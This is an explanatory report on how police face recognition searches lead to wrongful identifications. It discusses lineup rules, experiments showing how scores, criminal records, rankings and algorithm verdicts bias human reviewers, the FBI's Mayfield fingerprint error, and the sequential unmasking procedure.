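In 2020, *Policy and Procedure Recommendations for the Collection and Preservation of Eyewitness Identification*, by Wells, Kovera and colleagues, updated the American Psychology-Law Society's 1998 guidelines. One of its nine recommendations is that the police should have evidence-based grounds to suspect someone of the specific crime before putting that person in a lineup. According to the society's announcement on Newswise, the police should also write down these grounds beforehand.

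The table above shows why this helps. If the police put fewer innocent suspects in lineups, the starting probability is higher and a larger share of identifications are correct. But the recommendation covers lineups in general and leaves open whether a face search result is enough on its own. A detective could argue that a high similarity score is evidence.

Indiana has closed this gap. The Indiana Code's *Use of facial recognition technology* (2025) forbids police to hold a lineup for a suspect they found through face recognition unless they have other evidence that the suspect committed the crime. The law took effect on July 1, 2025, according to the Indiana Office of Court Services' *Eyewitness identification procedures* (2025). If police break the rule, the defendant can cite the violation in court to support a claim of misidentification, a milder remedy than excluding the identification.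 A Florida bill described in LobbyTools' *HB 875 Eyewitness Identification* (2026) proposed a similar rule, requiring police to have an evidence-based reason for every lineup.

Indiana's rule does not specify how strong the other evidence must be or what kind counts. Some evidence would satisfy its wording and add almost nothing. If the police search a gallery of local booking photographs, every candidate will have a local arrest record, so having one is no reason to suspect one candidate more than the others. A witness's description of the culprit's hair and build also adds little, since a lookalike will probably fit it too.

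Detroit has gone further. In August 2023, after Porcha Woodruff sued over her arrest, police chief James White blamed the lineup and compared it to putting "a suspect's twin in a lineup", according to Biometric Update's *Detroit police change facial recognition procedure as falsely accused woman sues*. The Detroit Police Department's *Eyewitness Identification and Lineups* (2023) then required a supervisor to confirm that there was an "independent basis" for suspecting someone before a photo lineup. It also prohibited using photographs derived from face recognition in the lineup.

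Banning the matched photograph from the lineup does little by itself, because a lookalike will still resemble the culprit in a different picture. It is also unclear whether the ban would have changed Woodruff's lineup. Biometric Update reports that the lineup included the picture the software had matched, but Argueta and colleagues write that the software matched an old booking photo and the police used an old license photo instead.

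The second stage was the settlement with Williams, part of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (2024). It tightened the requirement of an independent basis, which must now rest on reliable evidence rather than on a face search lead alone. Only people who saw the suspect in person can view a lineup, which would have excluded the security consultant who picked Williams. Officers may not tell the witness that they used face recognition.

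Even if the witness picks the suspect, the Detroit police may not make an arrest or request a warrant based only on the lead and the lineup. They also need independent evidence, and the policy's examples include phone data, DNA and a timeline of events. White had described the aim in 2023 as evidence that the suspect had the "means, ability and opportunity to commit the crime", according to Insurance Journal's *Detroit Agrees to $300K Settlement in Wrongful Shoplifting Accusation Case* (2024). A phone record can be wrong or misleading, but not because the suspect looks like the culprit.

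For four years, the settlement prevents the city from weakening these rules. It also required an audit of cases going back to February 2017 in which an arrest or warrant followed a face search. If the auditors found a case that rested only on the search, or only on the search and a lineup, the police had to notify the prosecutor.

Detroit also relies on several people approving each lead. *It didn't make sense at all* (2024) quotes a police statement to Michigan Public saying that the policy they adopted after the Williams case included "three independent sign offs". Under the 2024 rules, two examiners and a supervisor still sign each lead. They may well catch a careless comparison, but they all look at the same two faces, so a good enough lookalike can get past all three. Their agreement is therefore not independent evidence that the faces belong to the same person.

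The Facial Identification Scientific Working Group, which writes guidance for people who compare faces, proposed rules similar to Detroit's in a draft that was open for comment until May 8, 2026. As Fitzgerald summarizes it, police should call a face search result only a lead and look for other evidence to corroborate it. They should not arrest anyone on the lead alone, and an eyewitness identification should not be the only corroboration. Indiana's rule applies before the lineup and the draft's applies afterwards, while Detroit has both kinds of rule.

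### Whether a lineup counts as corroboration

Police policies have long described a face search result as a lead that needs further investigation. A detective who shows the suspect's photograph to a witness in a proper lineup can reasonably claim to have done that investigation. The witness saw the culprit in person, perhaps close up and from several angles, and so has information missing from a blurry still. Courts have long accepted such evidence. Lindsay and colleagues cite an official inquiry into lineups held in England and Wales in 1973, which found 347 cases where eyewitness identification was the only evidence against the accused. About 74% of those cases ended in a conviction.

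The ACLU of Maryland took the opposite position in a letter to the state police. A 2024 Maryland law allows face search results to establish probable cause only together with "additional, independently obtained evidence". The ACLU urged the police to specify that a lineup after a face search does not qualify, because the search tends to find a lookalike. It quoted Henry Perritt, a legal scholar who had defended face recognition but also thought the witness's choice might be too closely tied to the software's to be independent.

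This slightly overstates the evidence. Witnesses have information that the software lacks, and even with the largest gallery at Notre Dame, students picked the culprit 2.7 times as often as the lookalike. A witness's identification of a suspect found by software should therefore count as evidence, but for much less than if the police had found the suspect some other way. It is a poor choice as the only check on a software result before an arrest.

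The known cases also suggest that a specific rule works better than a general warning. The ACLU of Maryland points out that in most of the known wrongful arrests, the police had received a notice that the search result was only a lead. The notice in Nijeer Parks's case stated in capitals that the lead was not probable cause for an arrest. These notices called for further investigation without defining it, and the detectives held a lineup or showed the witness a photograph. A rule that lineups alone do not suffice would have required them to look for other evidence, such as the receipt that placed Parks thirty miles away.

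The other evidence should come before the lineup, as Indiana and Detroit require, for two reasons. The first is that a detective who already has an identification may not look very hard for evidence against it, so the order can matter in practice even though likelihood ratios can be multiplied in any order. The second is that a witness can't take the test again. Wells and colleagues advise against showing the same suspect to the same witness twice, and a witness who has already picked an innocent lookalike will be much less useful if the police later find the culprit. Phone records and receipts can be checked more than once, so it makes sense to check them first.

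The requirement can let guilty people go free. In some street robberies, the police have only a video and a victim, so Indiana's rule prevents a lineup even if the software has found the right man. How often this happens will depend on how much other evidence detectives can find once they have a name. In many of the documented wrongful arrests, finding other evidence would not have taken them long.

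## Choosing what the reviewer may see

Before detectives look for phone records or receipts, a reviewer has to decide whether the candidate's face matches the one in the probe image. Besides the two faces, the reviewer's screen usually shows other information, such as a score, a rank, a name, an arrest record or a verdict like "match". Whoever sets up the check can leave out any of these.

A reviewer who only compares faces doesn't need to see an arrest record. It is harder to decide whether to show an algorithm's scores, ranks and verdicts, because they are relevant to the comparison. A good algorithm is right more often than most people, so hiding its output may remove useful help along with the bias.

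### Scores and criminal records

In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, Stewart and Kukucka (2025) tested the effects of scores and personal histories on 149 American adults recruited online. In each of two simulated face searches, participants saw a surveillance image of a real suspect and three candidates. The researchers had found the candidates with a reverse image search, so all three were presumably innocent. Participants rated each candidate's similarity to the suspect from 1 to 7, then picked one as the culprit or answered "none of them".

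In one search, the candidates had "biometric confidence scores" of 98, 90 and 84. In the other, each candidate had a one-line biography. One had convictions for similar crimes and was recently out on parole, one was already in prison when the crime happened, and one had served in the Coast Guard. The researchers assigned the scores and biographies to the faces at random, so neither was evidence of who the culprit was.

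| Information beside the face | Average similarity rating | Share of identifications |
|---|---|---|
| Score of 98 | 4.21 | 34.5% |
| Score of 90 | 3.58 | 31.8% |
| Score of 84 | 3.20 | 33.6% |
| Convicted of similar crimes | 3.53 | 51.2% |
| In prison at the time | 3.22 | 26.2% |
| Served in the Coast Guard | 3.14 | 22.6% |

The shares cover only the people who picked someone, 110 in the search with scores and 84 in the search with biographies. The scores changed the similarity ratings by about a point but had no visible effect on whom people picked. The criminal record had a smaller effect on the ratings, and the overall difference between the three biographies just missed statistical significance (p = 0.058), but the man with the record received half of all identifications.

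It is not clear why the scores affected only the ratings. Stewart and Kukucka suggest that a story sways people more than a number does, or that people find faces of another race harder to compare and may therefore be easier to bias. The faces were all white in the search with scores and all Black in the search with biographies, and 69% of the participants were white. The experiment could also have missed a moderate preference by chance, because with 110 people the 34.5% for the top-scored face has a margin of error of about nine points. The face with the score of 98 always came first, so some of its higher rating may be due to its position.

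The participants did not pay close attention. When asked at the end which of six statements about the candidates were true, only 21 of the 149 made fewer than two mistakes. The researchers had planned to exclude everyone else but kept them. They argue that inattention usually weakens an effect, so the real bias may be larger. This is reasonable for the criminal record, since nobody can be swayed by a line they did not read. However, about a quarter of the identifications were of a man who was in prison at the time of the crime. Stewart and Kukucka suspect that some participants noticed the word "prison" and missed the dates.

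The participants were also untrained. The culprit was never among the candidates, so the experiment can't show whether a score helps people find the right person, as a real score, unlike a random one, often would. On the other hand, the candidates did not look much like the suspects. Real searches return closer lookalikes, and *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026) found that reviewers accept more wrong pairs as the faces become more similar.

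The result for criminal records fits earlier work. In an experiment that Stewart and Kukucka describe, mock investigators compared four suspects with a computer-generated likeness of the culprit. They thought it most resembled the suspect whom two eyewitnesses had supposedly implicated, although the researchers had chosen that suspect at random.

### What fingerprint examiners did with context and rank

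Professionals might be harder to sway than people taking an online survey. Much of the evidence on this comes from fingerprint examiners, whose work resembles a face search. A computer compares a crime-scene print with a database and returns a ranked list of prints, and the examiner decides whether any of them match.

Pacific Standard's *Bias and the Big Fingerprint Dust-Up* describes an early test by the researcher Itiel Dror. Five experts agreed to take part without knowing when or whether they would be tested. They then received prints they had matched in their own past cases, with different information about the case. Most changed their minds. In another experiment, according to Stewart and Kukucka, examiners changed 17% of their earlier judgements after hearing that the suspect had confessed or had a verified alibi. Some of these changes may have occurred because people do not always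 give the same answer twice. But ideally a confession would have no effect on the judgement, because it does not change the fingerprint.

Case information affects examiners more when the prints are difficult. This matters for face searches, where the probe image is often a dark or blurry still. Experience may not reduce the effect much. Stewart and Kukucka found only one study that directly compared experts with novices. It used a mock crime scene, and irrelevant information influenced experienced investigators as much as it did students.

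Dror and colleagues also tested the effect of rank. They gave 23 examiners 3,680 lists of about 15 prints each as part of their normal casework, and varied where the matching print appeared. The examiners spent more time on whichever print was at the top and were more likely to call it a match, whether or not it was one. They sometimes called the wrong print at the top a match even when the right one was further down the same list.

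The examiners presumably thought that the computer had put the prints in order of similarity, in which case it was sensible to look hardest at the first. The experiment shows that this habit leads to mistakes when the order is wrong. It did not test lists that examiners knew to be in random order, but they would have no reason to favor the first print in such a list.

The Dutch national police have hidden some of this information. Gibb and Riemen (2023) describe the police's fingerprint system, which Riemen manages, in *Toward better AFIS practice and process in the forensic fingerprint environment*. The system's candidate lists show each print with a file number and a score but no name. The examiner who first assesses a print knows about the case, but the examiners who compare it do not, and they never handle prints from their own region. The police were considering removing the score and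 shuffling the list, though Gibb and Riemen wanted more research first. They point out that when 95% of correct matches are at rank one, examiners may pay less attention to the lower candidates or skip them.

Shuffling removes the ranking, which is useful to the reviewer. Jennifer Coulson, the examiner in Robert Williams's case, typically compared only the top 25 or so candidates when the image was clear. With a shuffled list, she would have had to go through all of it or risk missing the right person. Long lists also make reviewers less accurate. Argueta and colleagues cite an experiment in which Australian government face examiners worked with lists of 10, 50 and 100 faces. With longer lists, they picked more wrong people and found the right one less often. It therefore makes sense for the software to cut the list to a manageable length before shuffling it.

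Stewart and Kukucka also suggest showing candidates one at a time, so that reviewers do not simply choose the best of the group, but shuffling has better support so far than any particular layout. In *Testing the effects of presentation modality and presence of similarity percentages* (Naser, Tessitore and colleagues, 2026), 180 untrained people looked for a face in lists of 50, using a copy of the Italian police's system. When the right person was absent, people who saw several faces on a screen together made fewer false identifications than people who saw them one at a time. The task mixed memory with matching, because participants had studied the face for five seconds beforehand but could also call it up for direct comparison.

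### The effect of a verdict

A verdict such as "same person" gives the reviewer an answer before they have looked. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, measured the effect of such verdicts with 376 volunteers, 33 of whom they later excluded. The volunteers judged 12 difficult pairs of faces. Some saw no label. The others saw each pair labelled "same person" or "different people" and were told either that the label came from a computer or that it came from another human. For each pair, half of these volunteers saw one label and half saw the opposite, so half the labels were wrong.

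Volunteers called two different people the same person 25% of the time when the pair was labelled "same person", 17% when it was labelled "different people", and 19% when it had no label. When the pair really was the same person, volunteers recognized this 72% of the time with the label "same person" and 66% with the label "different people".

A drop in accuracy can mean that people see less well or that they have become readier to give one of the answers. Signal detection theory, a standard method in psychology, separates the two. If *H* is the share of genuine pairs that people call the same and *F* is the share of mismatched pairs that they call the same, then

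d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where *z* converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a normal curve. A higher *d′* means that people tell the two kinds of pair apart better. A lower *c*, called the criterion, means that they need less resemblance before they say "same". In the experiment, *d′* was 1.24 with the label "same person" and 1.38 with "different people", a difference small enough to be chance. The criterion moved clearly, from 0.05 to 0.27. The volunteers could apparently see the faces as well as before, but the label changed how much resemblance they required.

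The labels swayed volunteers almost equally whether they were said to come from a person or a computer, even though more volunteers distrusted other people's ability to identify someone (18%) than a computer's (8%). Hiding a machine's verdict from the reviewer while still showing a colleague's would therefore achieve little.

The effect grows when the faces are harder to see. Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, repeated the experiment with 150 people and covered part of one face in some pairs with a digital mask. The verdict moved the criterion by 0.21 without masks, much as before, and by 0.45 with them. With masks, participants accepted 33% of the mismatched pairs when the verdict was "same person" and 13% when it was "different people". They were less accurate with the masks but just as confident, so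 they could not be relied on to notice the machine's influence.

In a follow-up with 497 people and masked faces, Barragan and colleagues stated how accurate the algorithm supposedly was. The shift was 0.25 when they gave its accuracy as 95% and 0.16 when they gave it as 65%. Only the second figure differed significantly from the earlier 0.45, and neither group became more accurate overall. (The algorithm was fictitious and, as before, right half the time.)

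A second study from 2025, *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* (Curley, Breese and colleagues), tested the effect of an expert's opinion. In it, 195 people watched short videos of someone walking down a corridor. They then read that a super-recognizer, someone exceptionally good at recognizing faces, had or had not matched the next photograph to the video, or that no super-recognizer had seen it. Finally, they saw the photograph and decided for themselves whether it matched.

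| Statement about the super-recognizer | Correct when the photograph showed the same person | Correct when it showed someone else |
|---|---|---|
| Said it matched | 84% | 76% |
| Had not seen it | 82% | 79% |
| Said it did not match | 76% | 83% |

A false "no match" clearly made people worse at recognizing the right person. A false "match" also lowered accuracy compared with no statement, but the difference was not significant. The result is therefore weaker evidence than the 2020 experiment that a false "match" leads to wrongful identifications. Participants also had to rely on memory, because the video was gone when the photograph appeared, so their task was closer to a witness's than a reviewer's. People with better face memory were no less biased, although only one participant scored high enough to count as a super-recognizer.

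Telling reviewers to ignore the verdict does not seem to work. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Fysh and Bindemann in which people were more accurate when the machine's answer was right, whether or not they were told to disregard it. Training may not solve the problem either. *Optimizing Face-matching with Artificial Intelligence (AI) through Trust Calibration* (Ng, 2024) found that face-matching professionals, like novices, did worse when the AI gave them wrong advice.

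### The case against hiding everything

The labels in the 2020 experiment were random, so following them could not improve anyone's accuracy. Real algorithms are much more accurate than random labels, and a reviewer who never sees their output may miss mismatches that the software would have caught.

In *Automated face recognition assists with low-prevalence face identity mismatches*, Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024) tested this with a real program. They showed Londoners 160 pairs of faces, only 16 of which showed different people. Impostors are also rare at passport checks, and people tend to miss them because they are rare. Participants judged each pair first without help and then with the program's output. One group of 54 saw a similarity score from 0 to 1, with 0.5 as the threshold for a match. Another group of 56 saw only "match" or "mismatch".

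Seeing the program's output made both groups much better, by about the same amount, at telling genuine pairs from mismatches. But the group that saw only verdicts leaned more towards "match" and so made more errors on mismatched pairs. People who saw scores changed their confidence more when the score was further from the threshold. People who saw only verdicts changed theirs equally for every pair, so they became overconfident about the pairs for which the program's result was least certain.

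However, the verdicts may not have caused the lean towards "match". Another 111 people judged the same pairs without any machine output and leaned that way about as much as the group with verdicts. Most pairs were genuine, so people would naturally get used to saying "match". The scores seem to have reduced this tendency.

The group with verdicts showed the lean even in judgements made before seeing the program's answer for that pair, and developed it within the first 40 pairs. Delaying the output in each case therefore does not fully remove the machine's influence, because its answers in earlier cases can affect the reviewer's next judgement.

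The program was right about all 160 pairs, and Mueller and colleagues told participants that it was over 99.9% accurate. Participants would have done best by copying it every time, but none did. The experiment is good evidence that accurate output helps, but it did not test whether a score helps people catch the program's mistakes. Ng tested this by placing scores beside wrong labels and found that the scores had no effect on people's decisions.

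*Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025) tested 129 people on 78 pairs of faces, each shown for two, five or ten seconds. After the faces disappeared, participants gave an answer, saw the verdict of a system that was right 92.3% of the time, and gave a final answer. Accuracy rose from 65.3% on the first answer to 78.9% on the final one. Participants switched to the system's answer 1,513 times when it was right and 138 times when it was wrong.

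Seeing the system's verdict improved average accuracy, but on the pairs the system got wrong, people's final answers were less accurate than their first ones. People who had only been guessing gave up a correct answer in 33% of these cases, compared with 7% for people who had felt certain. Participants could not look at the faces again, and a reviewer who can might be less easily swayed.

These results favor showing the machine's output when the reviewer's job is to reach the most accurate decision, and hiding it when the job is to catch the machine's errors. Hua and colleagues' participants did worse with the system's help than the system did alone, so there is little reason to add a human to such a process unless that person can notice mistakes the system misses.

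The balance also depends on how often the machine is right. In Howard and colleagues' experiment, the label "same person" raised correct acceptances from 70% to 72% and false ones from 19% to 25%. If both errors are equally bad, showing the label pays off only when

2p > 6(1 − p)

where *p* is the share of pairs with that label that are genuine. This means that *p* has to be above 75%. The figure is only an illustration, since the two-point gain could be chance. But it shows why the same screen might suit a border gate, where nearly all travelers carry their own passports, and not a police search in which the right person may be missing from the gallery. A wrongful arrest is also usually worse than a missed lead, which raises the bar further.

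The benefit of telling reviewers the software's accuracy is unclear. Kokje and colleagues gave 94 participants the predictions of a real program that was right about 93% of the time, and described its accuracy as 95%, 70% or unknown. The 70% figure made people more skeptical of both correct and incorrect predictions. When the program was wrong, people who saw that figure had odds of answering correctly about 1.4 times those of people who saw 95%. When it was right, their odds were about 17% lower. Participants' overall accuracy did not differ significantly.

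A better option is to use both the algorithm's score and the reviewer's judgement, but to produce them separately. Barragan and colleagues cite research in which averaging an algorithm's scores with similarity judgements that people had made independently improved accuracy. Howard and colleagues suggest that a third party could combine the two. The reviewer then does not need the score. In a face search, the third party has to remember that the software already used the score to select the candidate.

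### Which items to remove, delay or keep

For a police face search, the evidence supports these rules:

| Item | What to do |
|---|---|
| Criminal record and other case information | Remove it from the reviewer's screen and give it to the detective |
| Name | Remove it and use a file number |
| Rank | Remove it by shortening the list and then shuffling it |
| Similarity score | Delay it until the reviewer has recorded an answer |
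| Bare verdict | Remove it, and use the delayed score instead |
| Date and quality of the photographs | Keep them |

The rule for criminal records has the strongest support. As Stewart and Kukucka point out, others will assume that the reviewer's answer comes from the faces alone. If the reviewer has already taken the record into account, a detective who adds it again counts it twice. The reviewer therefore shouldn't see the record, even though it is real evidence and may lead them to the right person more often. The same applies to information in the candidate's favor. The detective should check whether he was in prison at the time, and can rule him out on that ground however similar the faces are.

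None of these experiments tested names on their own. Removing names is still sensible, because a name can reveal a person's ethnicity or remind an officer of an earlier case, and nobody needs it to compare two faces. Reviewers do need the date of each photograph, because a difference between two pictures could be due to ten years of aging.

The rule for scores is the least certain. In Stewart and Kukucka's experiment, random scores changed how similar the faces looked but not whom people picked, and in Mueller and colleagues' experiment, accurate scores helped. Delaying the score keeps some of that benefit and leaves a record of what the reviewer thought before seeing it. The score should appear with its threshold because it is hard to interpret alone.

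A passport check could reasonably use a different rule, because the officer has seconds to decide, the software is usually right, and most travelers are who they claim to be. If the officer sees the software's result, a score shown with its threshold is better than the word "match".

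## Choosing the order in which information is revealed

If a reviewer has to see something that may bias them, the designer of the check can still decide when they see it. In March 2004, FBI examiners wrongly matched Brandon Mayfield to a fingerprint from the Madrid bombings. They did not know then that he was a Muslim or that he had represented a convicted terrorist as a lawyer, so hiding names and arrest records would not have prevented the mistake. His own fingerprint misled them, and they had to look at it to do their job.

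### How the FBI misread the Madrid fingerprint

The US Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General investigated the case and published *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* in 2006. Spanish police had found the print on a bag of detonators. The FBI's computer searched millions of fingerprints and returned 20 candidates, including Mayfield. Daoud, who had left the print, was not in the database. An examiner named Green decided that the print was Mayfield's, and a second examiner and a unit chief agreed.

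The FBI arrested Mayfield on May 6. On May 19, a court-appointed expert also agreed with the match. That same day, the Spanish police told the FBI that they had identified Daoud. The court let Mayfield go home the next day, after two weeks in custody.

Fingerprint examiners rely mainly on points where a ridge ends or splits in two. The Madrid print and Mayfield's shared as many as ten such points, in similar positions and with the same number of ridges between them. This is extremely unusual for two different people, but a search of millions of prints is designed to find the closest ones. Ken Smith, an examiner who had spent 14 years on a board that investigated wrong identifications, told the Inspector General that he had seen 25 to 30 such errors, and that all but one involved a candidate from a computer search.

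However, Green charted 15 matching points, and five of them had no counterpart on Daoud's finger, so they could not have been in the Madrid print. The print was blurred or ambiguous in those places, and the Inspector General concluded that Green saw points there because Mayfield's print had suggested them. The office called this "circular reasoning". The examiners also relied on much smaller details, such as pores, and none of these matched Daoud's finger either.

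The best evidence of circular reasoning comes from Green's markings. He had marked seven points for the computer search, four as ridge endings and three as splits. After seeing Mayfield's print, he changed five of them. He reread the three splits as endings and one of the endings as a split, and he moved another ending by one ridge. The changes made the Madrid print fit Mayfield's better. Daoud's finger later showed that Green's first reading had been right for four of the five.

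Green therefore had a partial record of what he had seen before Mayfield's print could influence him, but he did not use it. He told investigators that he normally ignored these markings once he began comparing prints. FBI rules did not forbid this, and they did not require examiners to record their first reading at all. The extra points also took the total past 12, the number below which the FBI required a supervisor's written approval. (Approval would probably not have helped, since the unit chief agreed with Green.)

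### What the FBI changed

The Inspector General recommended that examiners record the features of a crime-scene print before comparing it with a known one, and give less weight to features they noticed only afterwards. The office's follow-up, *A Review of the FBI's Progress in Responding to the Recommendations* (2011), reports that the FBI now required examiners to finish analyzing the crime-scene print, on photographs and in written notes, before they saw any known print. If they later relied on a feature they had not marked, they had to mark it on a second photograph and leave the first unchanged. *The Madrid Fingerprint Error*, a presentation by the FBI examiner Gische, lists the same rule.

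The FBI did not require examiners to give late features less weight, although its training materials warned examiners to be careful with them. Another examiner can tell from two photographs which points came late, but the first examiner can still count those points in full. Green's case suggests that such a record helps little if nobody has to act on it.

### Three versions of sequential unmasking

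Forensic scientists have developed a general procedure, called sequential unmasking, to prevent this kind of backward reasoning. In its developed form it works like this:

1. The reviewer examines the unknown item alone.
2. The reviewer records its features and its quality, including what is too unclear to read.
3. The reviewer commits to a judgement about which features a matching candidate must have and which would rule a candidate out.
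4. Someone else reveals the candidate, and then any other information the reviewer needs, in a set order.
5. The reviewer logs every later change with a reason, and rules set in advance limit which changes count.

Sequential unmasking was first proposed for DNA analysis. A sample from a crime scene may be degraded or contain several people's DNA, so analysts can disagree about which alleles (genetic variants) are in it. Forensic Bioinformatics' *Sequential Unmasking* reproduces the original proposal, a 2008 letter by Dan Krane and ten colleagues, and the debate that followed.

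Under their proposal, the analyst first lists the alleles in the sample, judges how many people contributed to it, assesses how likely it is that the test missed any alleles, and writes down which alleles would include or exclude a person. The analyst then sees the profile of someone whose DNA should be there, such as an assault victim, and works out what is left over. Next, the laboratory calculates how common matching profiles are in the population. The analyst sees the suspect's profile last, so it cannot influence any of these steps.

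According to *Cognitive and human factors in legal layperson decision making*, the 2015 version, linear sequential unmasking, added what its authors called "a balanced restriction" on changes after the analyst sees the suspect's material. In *Interpretation errors in DNA profiling*, Krane presents writing down the conclusions as the main difference from the 2008 version. But the 2008 letter already included a request for full documentation, so the limit on changes seems to be the more important addition.

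Analysts using the linear version also state how confident they are in each reading. Roger Koppl proposed marking certain readings green, low-certainty readings yellow and questionable readings red. This lets a laboratory treat a change to a red reading differently from a change to a green one. But if the laboratory counts every change as a mistake, analysts may mark too many readings as uncertain or try to guess the suspect's profile. Koppl concluded that the labels' benefit depends on how the laboratory handles errors.

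Biedermann and Gittelson (2019), in *Commentary on "Strategic choice in linear sequential unmasking"*, object that analysts should worry about whether a reading is true, not whether they will have to reverse it. They suggest scoring analysts' stated probabilities as one would score a weather forecaster's:

penalty = (*p* − *x*)²

Here *p* is the probability the analyst gives, and *x* is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. An analyst who is 80% sure and says so gets a penalty of 0.04 if right and 0.64 if wrong, or 0.16 on average. Claiming certainty would raise the average to 0.20, so honest reporting gives the lower expected penalty. The laboratory can calculate this score only when it knows the true answer, as in a training exercise.

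Biedermann and Gittelson also point out that a later change does not prove that the first reading was a mistake, because the analyst may have made the best use of the information available at the time.

The 2021 version, linear sequential unmasking-expanded, covers everything an expert might need to know, not only the suspect's sample. As *Evaluating the validity of testimony* describes it, experts see only information relevant to their task. They start with the evidence itself and then take the rest in an order based on three criteria, going first to what is least biasing, most objective and most relevant. *Operation makalu air crash* gives examples from identifying the victims of a plane crash by their teeth:

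- **Biasing power:** Asking a relative whether the dead person had lost their upper right tooth is strongly biasing, because it suggests the answer.
- **Objectivity:** A photograph of the teeth is usually more objective than a dentist's chart, so it should come first.
- **Relevance:** The type of fillings is essential, while a history of gum disease matters less.

The criteria can conflict. In a face search, the candidate's photograph is the most relevant item after the probe image, and also the most biasing. The rule that the evidence comes first settles this case, but other cases need judgement. In *Biased and Biasing*, Itiel Dror, one of the method's developers, applies the same idea to detectives, arguing that they should watch a video of the crime before reading what witnesses said about it.

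### The case manager

Someone has to hold the information that the reviewer has not seen yet. In the 2008 letter, this person is a case manager, who is qualified, knows the file, decides which samples to test and how, and passes the results to the analyst in stages. The analyst therefore never has to read the file to find out what the laboratory needs.

In a face search, the case manager would talk to the detective, choose the still, run the software and withhold the candidate list from the reviewer until the reviewer had described the still. In Robert Williams's case, Jennifer Coulson did both jobs. If someone else had run the search, she could have described the thief's nose and facial hair in writing before seeing the 243 similar faces.

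The case manager can also leak information to the reviewer. A note that the third candidate is urgent would reveal whom the detective suspects. Krane and colleagues recommended an "information firewall" to prevent such leaks. This could be a form with fixed fields and no room for comments.

### An example with a blurred surveillance image

Suppose a camera near the ceiling of a shop recorded a thief in a baseball cap. The reviewer receives a still and the rest of the video, but no candidates or witness descriptions. They write that the image is blurred, that the cap covers the hairline and shades the eyes, and that the steep angle probably makes the chin look shorter. They conclude that the image may be good enough to rule people out but too poor to show that two faces belong to the same person. They then describe each feature and say how sure they are.

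The case manager now reveals the candidates, and the reviewer's notes on one of them might look like this:

| Feature | Before any candidate appeared | After seeing the candidate | How to treat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left ear | Lobe hangs free; sure | No change; the candidate's lobe hangs free too | Count the similarity in full |
| Spot on right cheek | Mole, shadow or image error; unsure | A mole, like the candidate's | Give it almost no weight |
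| Bridge of nose | Straight; sure | Slightly bent, like the candidate's | Keep the first reading and count a difference |
| Chin | Too blurred to describe | Has a cleft, like the candidate's | Do not count it |
| Width of jaw | Wide; fairly sure | Narrower, because the lens stretches the edge of the picture | Accept it if the lens really does this |

The change to the jaw is acceptable because the reason for it, possible lens distortion, doesn't depend on who the thief is. The reviewer should still check whether another object at the edge of the frame is stretched too, because seeing the candidate may have prompted them to look for an excuse.

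The other changes are suspect because their only support is the candidate's face. An Interpol fingerprint guide that the Inspector General quotes recommends asking what would happen if the situation were reversed. If the candidate had clear skin, the reviewer would probably have dismissed the spot as a shadow. In that case the spot would have fitted any candidate, so it cannot help to identify this one.

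Suppose, using invented numbers, that each of the thief's three features appears independently in one in four wrong candidates, and that the right person would have all three. If the reviewer recorded all three before seeing the candidate and the candidate has them, the likelihood ratio is 4 × 4 × 4 = 64. If the reviewer took two of them from the candidate's face, those two would have matched whoever appeared, so the ratio is only 4. A report that just listed three matching features would look the same in both cases.

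### How good the evidence is

The case for sequential unmasking rests largely on experiments showing that context can bias examiners. These experiments show that some remedy is needed, but not how well this one works. Soon after the 2008 letter appeared, the biologist Jeffrey Wells agreed that a suspect's profile should not influence the reading of a sample, but noted that nobody knew how often it did. Laboratories could therefore adopt the procedure without finding out whether it helped.

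Krane and colleagues replied that scientists in most fields already use blind procedures, and that it would be foolish to assume DNA analysts were immune to such a common human tendency. Brent Ostrum then reviewed the studies they had cited and found that several had tested only students. In two small studies of real fingerprint experts, misleading information had mostly pushed the experts away from a match. These findings are a reason to be careful about the size and direction of the effect, though Mayfield's case shows that examiners can also err toward a match.

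Langenburg, Bochet and Ford tried to gauge how large the problem was and how much sequential unmasking mattered in a 2014 study. In *Do Observer Effects Matter?* (2015), Koppl, Charlton and colleagues argued that the study's scoring appeared subjective and that its methods could not support its conclusions. Biedermann and Gittelson wrote in 2019 that controlled experiments were the best way to find out whether linear sequential unmasking improves on the original version.

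Such an experiment could give two groups of reviewers the same unclear images and the same candidates, some right and some wrong. One group would describe each image before seeing the candidate, and the researchers would compare the groups' errors. Trials that give people an AI's advice before or after they make their own judgement are similar, but the people who judge first give an answer rather than a detailed description.

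Counting errors in ordinary casework would take too long to show whether the FBI's new rules work. In 2002, an FBI unit chief testified that the laboratory had made a wrong identification about once every 11 years on average. The Inspector General did not check this figure, which covers only discovered errors. If it is roughly right, the FBI would need many decades to tell whether the rules had halved the rate. According to Gische, the FBI also reviewed earlier cases in which a computer search had led to an identification from a single print, and found no wrong identifications.

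There is better evidence that laboratories can use the procedure. The FBI made the linear approach part of its standard method. CSAFE's *A Practical Tool for Information Management in Forensic Decisions* (2025) summarizes a tool, first published in 2022, that helps laboratories apply the expanded version. *Science serving justice* mentions another tool for managing bias, which Camilleri and colleagues developed and put into use. Among other things, the tool removes irrelevant case information.

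Sequential unmasking also cannot remove real similarities. If Green had followed it, he might not have counted the five points he read into the Madrid print, but the ten real similarities would have remained. The Inspector General thought that a more rigorous examination could have prevented the error, partly because the examiners had explained away differences between the prints. A blurred face may have fewer noticeable differences, and an honest description written in advance will often fit a good lookalike.

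### Objections to the procedure

William Thompson, a co-author of the 2008 letter, used a mathematical model to show that irrelevant information can lead forensic examiners to accept a match on less evidence, and that this can markedly increase the risk of convicting an innocent person. *Science, evidence, law, and justice* describes his work as a reply to the argument that context makes forensic decisions more accurate, so examiners lose something useful without it. The model does not show how often these effects occur.

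The procedure also withholds less information than the objection suggests. The case manager can account for the surface a DNA sample came from if it affects how the laboratory should extract the DNA. A face reviewer can likewise know which lens the camera had.

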